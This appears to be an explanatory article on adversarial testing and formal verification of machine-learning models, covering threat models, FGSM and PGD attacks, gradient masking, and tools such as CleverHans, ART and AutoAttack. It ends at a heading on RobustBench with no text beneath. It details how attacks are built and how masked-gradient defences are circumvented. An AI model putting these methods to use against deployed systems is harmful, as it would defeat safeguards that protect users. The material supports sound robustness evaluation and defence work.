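# Standard public tools for adversarial testing and verification of machine-learning models before deployment

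## What adversarial testing and formal verification each establish

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that, within stated limits, no such input exists. Developers and auditors can use public software to do either on a finished model before its release. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the ideas are easiest to follow there.

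Ordinary testing measures how a model does on typical inputs, so it is poor at catching rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately to make the system fail.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

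An adversarial example is an input altered, within agreed limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each number in a photograph by at most 0.007, which for GoogLeNet, the classifier they used, matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet's answer changed.

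The agreed limits come from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attack on an image classifier may count as a success if it causes any wrong answer, whereas someone who writes malware succeeds only if the detector classifies it as harmless. For images, the usual limit on what the attacker can do is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. The size of a change is most often measured with the maximum norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by as many as two steps. This kind of budget makes little sense for malware, because the altered program can look as different as the attacker likes provided it still does its damage.

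Some limit on the attacker is necessary, because one who can rewrite the model's parameters or swap the picture for another defeats any model. Carlini and colleagues say that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. They concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, but defend testing with them because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones, so a bad result on such a test is more informative about the real world than a good one.

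Results also depend on the threat model being tested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attack objectives. It gives the example of a backdoor planted during training and a patch that degrades performance at run time, whose success rates measure different risks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly distinguishes poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model. The image-classifier tools discussed here simulate evasion.

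### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacker's task as a maximisation. With the maximum norm as the measure of size, it reads:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and δ the change made to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The attacker looks for the permitted δ that gives the highest loss, and succeeds if the model assigns the changed image to a wrong class.

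The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Both attacks work within a fixed budget, but others search for the smallest change that causes an error, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

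None of these methods is sure to find the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached peaks of nearly the same height every time. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but they could not rule out an isolated higher peak that PGD would miss.

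How well an attack works depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so must either estimate the gradient from many queries or build adversarial examples on a substitute model, which may not work on the target. With grey-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameter values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also includes limits on the attacker's queries, computing power and time in the threat model.

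Testers mostly assume white-box access, even where a real attacker would lack it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), they do so because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. A model that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. But gradient-based attacks can fail because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend also running a gradient-free attack, which uses less information. If it does better, that is strong evidence of masking.

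### Two bounds on one number

Adversarial testing gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right under every change the threat model allows. Formal verification gives a lower bound. Goodfellow and Papernot explained the difference in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." If testing finds n inputs on which the model fails, the engineer knows that at least n such inputs exist. The engineer would like to know that there are at most n, which requires verification.

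An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. The lower bound, called certified accuracy, is the share of inputs for which the verifier finds a proof.

A verifier handles one input at a time. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the task as finding the smallest margin between the model's score for the correct class and its score for any other class, across all changes to the input that the budget permits. If that margin is above zero, no permitted change can cause an error. Finding the exact margin takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers calculate a lower bound instead. A lower bound above zero still proves robustness for that input, but one below zero is inconclusive because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

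Verifiers that can report failure where no adversarial example exists are called incomplete. A complete verifier reports failure only where one exists, but the problem it solves is NP-complete, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues point out that an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one existed would itself be a complete verifier. Given unlimited time, adversarial testing and formal verification would give the same robustness figure.

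### A worked example

In an invented example, a model misclassifies 150 of a developer's 1,000 test images before any are altered. An attack finds adversarial examples for another 270, and a verifier proves that 400 images are safe within the same perturbation limit.

The model therefore fails on at least 150 + 270 = 420 images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 58%. The 400 proofs show that it is at least 40%. The other 1,000 − 420 − 400 = 180 images are undecided, because the attack could not break them and the verifier could not prove them robust. Now suppose the developer changes the tools but not the model.

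| Tools used (invented figures) | Images the attack breaks | Images the verifier proves safe | True robust accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack and verifier | 270 | 400 | 40% to 58% | 180 |
| Weaker attack | 150 | 400 | 40% to 70% | 300 |
| Stronger verifier | 270 | 500 | 50% to 58% | 80 |

The weaker attack raises the upper figure by twelve points, even though the model is just as fragile. If a developer publishes only the accuracy under attack, a weaker test makes the model look more robust, and readers have no way to tell. The weakness may be unintentional. Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack could perform very differently depending on which library's code they ran.

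The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack makes the model fail, depends on whether one counts images the model already got wrong before the attack. In the first row of the table, counting them gives 420 failures out of 1,000, or 42%. Excluding those 150 images gives 270 out of 850, or about 32%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original correctly before an altered version counts as an adversarial example.

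Each proof also covers only one image and its immediate surroundings. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that nobody can list in advance every natural input around which a classifier's answer should stay constant, and that the small neighbourhoods researchers use are somewhat arbitrary. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, the 40% and the 58% are estimates for new images of the same kind, each with a sampling error of about three points, but they establish nothing about other kinds of images.

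### How wide the gap is in practice

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds on the robust accuracy of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The upper bound was 48%. A slow verifier working alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first and using the slow one only on the remaining inputs certified 36% in 72 minutes. The slow verifier had often failed to converge, so more than half of the original 26-point gap between the certified share and the upper bound came from the verification, not the network.

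*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The teacher network was trained on adversarial examples, and the student network was trained to learn from the teacher under an objective that also made the student's behaviour easier to verify formally.

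| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies within a band of about three points, while the teacher's could be anywhere from roughly zero to 72.41%. The attack results suggest that the teacher may well be more robust, but nobody has shown it. The "about 0%" figure rests on little evidence, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds and Melis and colleagues put the whole test set at zero on that basis. Certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is, so a low figure should not be treated as evidence of fragility.

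### The kinds of shared tool

Both bounds depend on the tools as well as the model, so two teams can compare results only if they know which parts of their tests were the same. Public tools differ in how much of the test they standardize.

| Tool | What it supplies | What the tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Code for many separate attacks | Which attacks to run, and every setting |
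| Fixed attack suite | A chosen set of attacks with their settings | The model, the test images and the budget |
| Verifier | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | The property to prove and the time limit |
| Specification format | A common way to write the property down | The property itself |
| Standard test set | The same inputs for everyone, often with a scoring rule | The model, and how to run it |
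| Test harness | Software that loads a model, runs tests, scores the answers and records the results | Which tests to run |

An attack library such as CleverHans provides reference code so that teams don't have to write the attacks themselves, but two teams can use the same library and still run quite different tests. A fixed suite removes most of that variation. However, Carlini and colleagues argue that existing attacks at their default settings are never sufficient for judging a new defence, because their designers tuned them against older ones. They call for an adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence by someone who knows how it works, which no suite can include in advance. For language models, the results of a standard test set depend heavily on its scoring rule, because a judge has to decide whether an answer counts as a failure.

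### What "before deployment" adds

NIST notes that developers usually validate and test a model before putting it to use. By then the model is finished, and a tester inside the company can use its parameters to run white-box attacks or a verifier. An outside auditor may only be able to query the model, and in that case cannot compute exact gradients or produce proofs.

Time before release is also limited. At the 1,000 seconds per image that Melis and colleagues allowed, the 180 undecided images in the invented example would take up to 50 hours on one machine, and they might still be undecided. After release, an attacker can spend longer than that on a single image.

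The tester also has to help someone decide whether to release a model. The proofs are enough to show that the invented model meets a robust accuracy requirement of 35%, and the attack is enough to show that it fails one of 60%. Neither shows whether it meets a requirement of 50%, so the developer can pay for more testing, lower the perturbation budget and claim less, or release the model without knowing. Choosing between the two CIFAR-10 networks involves a different tradeoff. The student comes with a guarantee, but its ordinary accuracy is more than nine points lower. Carlini and colleagues hold that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm.

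## CleverHans: reference code for attacks

CleverHans is an open-source Python library of ready-made attacks on machine-learning models. Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, created it to measure how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples (Goodfellow and Papernot, *Breaking things is easy*, 2016). The first version contained one attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and one defence, adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

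Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) made the case for the library in its first technical report, *cleverhans v0.1*. Suppose a researcher reports that a new model keeps 70% accuracy under attack. The model may be robust, or the researcher may have written a weak version of the attack. A bug that weakens the attack is easy to miss because it makes the researcher's own model look better. If everyone runs the same code, bugs in their own versions can no longer explain why one model scores higher than another. Goodfellow and his colleagues went further and promised that with CleverHans, high accuracy on a benchmark would correspond to a robust model.

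### What the library fixed and what it left to the user

The library came with rules for numbering versions and reporting results. A bug fix that changes the result of any test has to raise the first number in the version, for example from 1.4.2 to 2.0.0, and the release notes then say whether earlier results are still valid. Researchers should always report the version number, the attacks they ran and the value of every setting. Anyone comparing a new model with an old result should use the version that produced the old result.

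The technical report offers a model sentence for researchers to copy. The sentence reports 71.3% accuracy on a test set altered using FGSM with ε at 0.3, in version 0.1.0 of the library. Another team with the same model and data could repeat that test exactly. But the sentence doesn't explain the choice of FGSM or of 0.3 for ε, and the library had no rule about either. The library also didn't supply test images or prepare the data, so users had to do both and describe what they had done.

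These choices can matter more than the code. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε at 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all pictures into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The researchers got 70% only because they tested with FGSM alone, and a perfect copy of FGSM would have given them the same misleading figure.

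### The fast gradient sign method, step by step

FGSM moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It finds the directions by computing the gradient once and keeping only the sign of each entry. If a new value falls outside the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels, the code can clip it to that range.

In the notation used earlier, the change to the input is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

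A model with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the model compute the score 2a − b − 0.1 and choose the correct class whenever the score is positive. At a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 the score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the model is right. The attacker wants the score to fall, so the loss can simply be the score with its sign reversed. The gradient of that loss is −2 for a and +1 for b, and the signs are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.15, the attack lowers a to 0.15 and raises b to 0.35:

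$$2(0.15) - 0.35 - 0.1 = -0.15$$

The score is now negative, so the model picks the wrong class. Each input value moved by ε = 0.15, and the score fell by 0.45, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1. No permitted change can lower a linear score further, so the attack can serve as a proof as well as a test. If ε is below 0.1, the score cannot reach zero, and the model is certain to classify this input correctly.

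The same sum explains why tiny changes can defeat an image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the fall in a linear score grows with the number of inputs, while ε stays the same. With 10,000 pixel values, weights averaging 0.01 in size and an ε of 0.01, the score can move by 1. In their test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, so FGSM approximates their loss as linear around the original image. It still worked well on the networks of the time. At the same ε, it caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deeper network trained on handwritten digits.

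The formula for FGSM in the technical report omits the sign function. In the two-input example, that version would change *a* by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, twice the permitted amount. A programmer following the printed formula would have built a different attack, which is a good reason to share code.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one large step. If the loss curves, the best direction at the start may be a poor one further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient again after each small step:

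$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, repeats the step a set number of times and may then start again from another random point. It succeeds if any run ends in a wrong answer.

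In the two-input example, PGD starts at the original input with α = 0.1. The first step gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, with a score of 0. The second gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. Both values are now 0.2 from their starting points, which exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the projection brings them back to 0.15 and 0.35. The score is −0.15, the same as with FGSM, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

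Taking more steps makes the attack much stronger on a neural network. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to resist PGD and then attacked it with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 56.1% under FGSM. Seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. Three teams could therefore test the same model with correct code, follow every reporting rule and publish accuracies up to ten points apart. More restarts also strengthen the attack. On their handwritten-digit model, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

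FGSM, the weaker attack, is also a poor one to train against. When the perturbation budget was large, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD. A developer who trained and tested with FGSM would see an excellent result and miss this weakness.

### What happens when the gradient is zero

Both attacks depend on the gradient, and it is easy to build a model whose gradient is zero. Suppose the developer of the two-input model rounds a and b to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score. Rounding doesn't change a = 0.3 or b = 0.2, so the score there is still 0.3. But rounding also removes any very small change to either input, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero.

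When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original input whatever the value of ε. The model classifies that input correctly, and the developer records the model as robust. The attack code is correct, but the model is as fragile as before, because a = 0.15 and b = 0.35 are both multiples of 0.05 and still give −0.15.

PGD does no better, since the gradient is zero at almost every point and the attack stays where it started. About one point in twenty within the budget makes this model fail, so a few dozen random restarts would probably find a failure. Restarts would probably help less with an image, which has thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random changes tend to cancel out, with an average effect of zero on a linear score.

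Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used the same device against CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image to estimate how large a change the model can withstand. He rounded the input to steps of 1/255. This removes only precision finer than 8 bits, which an ordinary digital image does not have anyway, but CLEVER then measures a gradient of zero and gives the model an excellent score. Masking can also happen by accident. Some networks contain units whose output flattens out at high and low values, and the computer may round the gradient there to zero. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that taking the sign of the gradient helps when the gradient is tiny, because its size no longer matters. Taking the sign does not help when the gradient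 is exactly zero.

### Did a CleverHans test "conclusively" show anything?

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that if a defence keeps high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, the test "conclusively shows that the defense is strong." The rounding model is a counterexample because it keeps perfect accuracy under a correct implementation of FGSM but has no defence against anyone who tries a = 0.15 and b = 0.35.

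The claim is odd because the people who made it already knew about gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues had named and demonstrated the problem in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on FGSM examples with a small ε of 0.15, then attacked it with ε at 0.3. FGSM applied directly to the classifier succeeded 10.12% of the time. They also trained a substitute model, using only the labels that the classifier gave to inputs they chose. Adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the original classifier 38.54% of the time. The second attack used far less information and succeeded almost four times as often, so the classifier's own gradients must have been misleading.

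Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) had explained the same thing to a general audience in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, four months before the June "conclusively" post. They imagined a classifier that outputs only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Small changes to the picture no longer change the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, but the model still mistakes the same pictures for cats as before. The June post itself warns that a model which resists FGSM may be vulnerable to attacks that need more computation.

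They may have meant something narrower, since the sentence follows a passage about researchers whose own attack code is weak. A shared implementation does address that problem. If the library's code is sound, a developer who reports a high score against CleverHans can't be accused of implementing the attack incorrectly. But an attack can also fail because it doesn't suit the model, and reference code doesn't prevent that.

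The same post also claims that an attack that often succeeds against a CleverHans defence is conclusively strong. This claim is better supported, because anyone can run the model on the altered input and see the wrong answer. But a high success rate shows only that the attack is strong against that defence. By April 2018, Goodfellow was calling masking a "key flaw" in judging defences by attacking them.

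### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, measured how common the problem was in published research. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to a white-box attacker. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one that was claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not proposed as a defence.

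Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from how the defence works. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the threat model in each defence's paper.

The defences made the gradient unreliable in three ways. Some included an operation, such as rounding, that doesn't pass on a useful gradient. Others made random changes to the input or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. A few used such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost zero or became extremely large. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still uses this classification. The table lists four of the defences, each without additional adversarial training.

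| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy in the defenders' own test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: replace each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | Rounding | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations: compress, crop or rebuild the image first | Rounding and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
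| PixelDefend: clean the image with a generative model | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the defences used different image collections and budgets. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which also cleans the image with a generative model and still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly after the attack.

Athalye and colleagues got past rounding by keeping it when computing the model's answer and replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the two-input example, the attacker would keep the rounding when checking the score and ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient of the loss is then −2 and +1 again, and FGSM moves the inputs to a = 0.15 and b = 0.35. To get past randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The team that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack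 over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

They used existing search methods for this, including PGD, for between 100 and 10,000 steps. They added a usable gradient, which required a person to read each defence and work out what was blocking the search. A library can supply the search, and even the averaging, but its user has to recognise when the standard version won't work.

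The study tests the reasoning behind the 2017 claim more directly than it tests CleverHans, because the defenders chose their own attacks and some chose poorly. One team had evaluated a randomised defence with a single gradient step. But poor code does not explain the results for thermometer encoding. The team that proposed it had built a multi-step attack especially for it, and reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack and also got 80%. Their own attack then reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Reference code would have confirmed the 80%, and a developer who trusted that figure would have chosen the less robust model.

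Two defences did not rely on masking. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy with a budget of about 8/255, and a related method kept 15% with about half that budget. Athalye and colleagues could not push either defence below the accuracy its authors had claimed. Both sets of authors had tested with strong attacks and reported modest figures, which may be why the figures held up. Neither figure is a proven lower bound, so a better attack could still reduce it.

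### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that a tester can look for without knowing how a defence works:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.
- An attack with no limit on the budget still fails on some inputs.

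The rounding model shows several of these symptoms. FGSM finds no adversarial examples at ε = 0.15 or even at ε = 100, a budget large enough to force any answer. About one random guess in twenty succeeds. The original results for thermometer encoding also showed a symptom, since adversarial examples made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

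Athalye and colleagues warn that these symptoms may not reveal every case. When a symptom does appear, the tester knows that the accuracy figure is too high but not by how much. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes the usual next step as designing a stronger attack for that network, which is slow and often not straightforward. Four years after the ICLR study, researchers still had no standard procedure for designing such attacks.

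### What Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added

Later libraries covered more models and more kinds of attack. The attacks in CleverHans ran on TensorFlow, one of several frameworks for building neural networks, so a developer who used PyTorch could not apply them directly. Foolbox, which Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released in 2017, worked with several frameworks. Its attacks measured robustness by searching for the smallest change that would cause an error, rather than counting errors at a fixed ε, so users did not have to choose ε in advance. Masked gradients still cause such attacks to overestimate how large a change the model can withstand.

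IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which followed in 2018, has the widest scope. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, it works with TensorFlow, PyTorch and many other frameworks, and handles tables, audio and video as well as images. Besides evasion and poisoning, it covers extraction and inference attacks. In an extraction attack, someone copies a model by querying it and studying the answers. In an inference attack, someone uses the model to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. A developer releasing a medical model may worry more about inference than about altered pixels, and robust accuracy does not measure that risk.

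The early libraries concentrated on deep neural networks. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *secml*, name this as a limitation of CleverHans, Foolbox and the version of ART then available. Their own library can also attack older kinds of model, such as support vector machines and random forests. ART has since broadened, and the OECD's entry for it lists scikit-learn and XGBoost, which many developers use for such models.

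Having more attacks and frameworks doesn't make it easier to choose among them. A developer could use ART to run FGSM once on the rounding model and report perfect robustness, just as with CleverHans. secml is more useful here because it can run CleverHans attacks on PyTorch models and record the loss at every step for the tester to plot. For the rounding model, the plot would be a flat line, showing the tester that the attack had never moved.

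## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed set of attacks and a public ranking

Users of an attack library must choose the attack, the loss, the step size and the number of steps. AutoAttack fixes these choices by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as the minimum test for any new defence. They argued that advice alone had not been enough, because even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini, Athalye and colleagues sometimes failed to test their defences properly.

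### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops improving after a few steps, so running it longer achieves little. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross a pixel's whole permitted range, and may halve it at set checkpoints.

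In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, APGD halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. It then continues from the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and shrinks to 8/255, then 4/255 and so on. The early steps explore the permitted region and the later ones refine the best result. If the tester allows 1,000 steps instead of 100, the checkpoints come proportionally later and the exploration lasts ten times as long.

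Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It mostly lost on models with masked gradients, where very large steps happened to work best. APGD's main benefit is that users don't have to try six versions of PGD. Its average gain was small, lowering average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most successful single version of PGD.

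### A loss that scaling cannot flatten

Changing the loss made more difference. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The model computes this probability from the raw scores it gives to all the classes, called logits.

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 87%, and the attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 keeps the classes in the same order, so the model gives the same answer to every image and is exactly as fragile as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so PGD can no longer attack the model.

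Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The denominator is the gap between the highest logit and the third highest. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is

$$\frac{3 - 5}{5 - 1} = -0.5$$

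and after the multiplication it is

$$\frac{300 - 500}{500 - 100} = -0.5$$

Because of the denominator, scaling the logits changes neither the loss nor its gradient. Without it, the loss would have gone from −2 to −200. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right, and it is positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one.

A model with one published defence classified 81.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 44.5% with the DLR loss. Dividing the model's logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective, which confirms that the size of the logits had weakened the attack. Averaged over all 43 models, accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR.

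The DLR loss removes only this cause of masking. The rounding model described earlier, for example, has a zero gradient whatever loss the attacker uses.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss and nine times with a targeted form of the DLR loss. Each targeted run tries to make the model misclassify the image as a different one of the nine wrong classes it scores highest. On CIFAR-10 and the larger image collections, the targeted form lowered accuracy more than the untargeted form for almost every model.

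### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, one of the other two attacks, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if that change fits within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it avoids problems caused by the loss but still fails when the logits give no useful gradient.

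Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour, and repeats this for up to 5,000 queries. It could find failures that a gradient attack misses because of rounding.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five published CIFAR-10 defences with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

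| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
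| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other for ordinary adversarial training, but can differ widely for the other defences. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images, while Square Attack lowered it more than any gradient-based attack did. On Bilateral Adversarial Training, accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower than under any single one because the attacks succeeded on different images.

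No single attack was best on every model, but targeted APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable. On the deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. APGD with the cross-entropy loss was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 scored lower than their papers had claimed. Thirteen scored more than 10 points lower, and eight of those more than 30 points lower. One model trained on handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero.

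The one exception scored 0.03 points higher than claimed. Its developers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. Careful manual testing could evidently produce the same result as AutoAttack, but few developers had tested that carefully.

Testing randomised defences requires a modified version of AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. In nine such tests by Croce and Hein, accuracy was always lower than claimed, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

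About a quarter of the deterministic models had therefore been badly overrated, and most of the rest only slightly. Some of the small differences may be noise, since several papers had tested on only some of the images. The large differences are real and changed the ranking. Several defences that had been presented as the best available were less robust than the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had published years earlier.

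In the re-evaluation, AutoAttack also came close to the true robust accuracy of one model, the most robust classifier of handwritten digits. The model had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack's upper bound was 93.96%. Few models have a proof nearly that tight, so for most, nobody knows how far AutoAttack's figure is above the true one.

AutoAttack's fixed suite can also rank recent models differently from PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, reports the accuracy of RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack. One model scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%. A buyer who saw only the PGD results would have picked the one that scored lower under AutoAttack, though a gap of 0.7 points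 on 1,000 images could easily be chance.

### RobustBench and its rules

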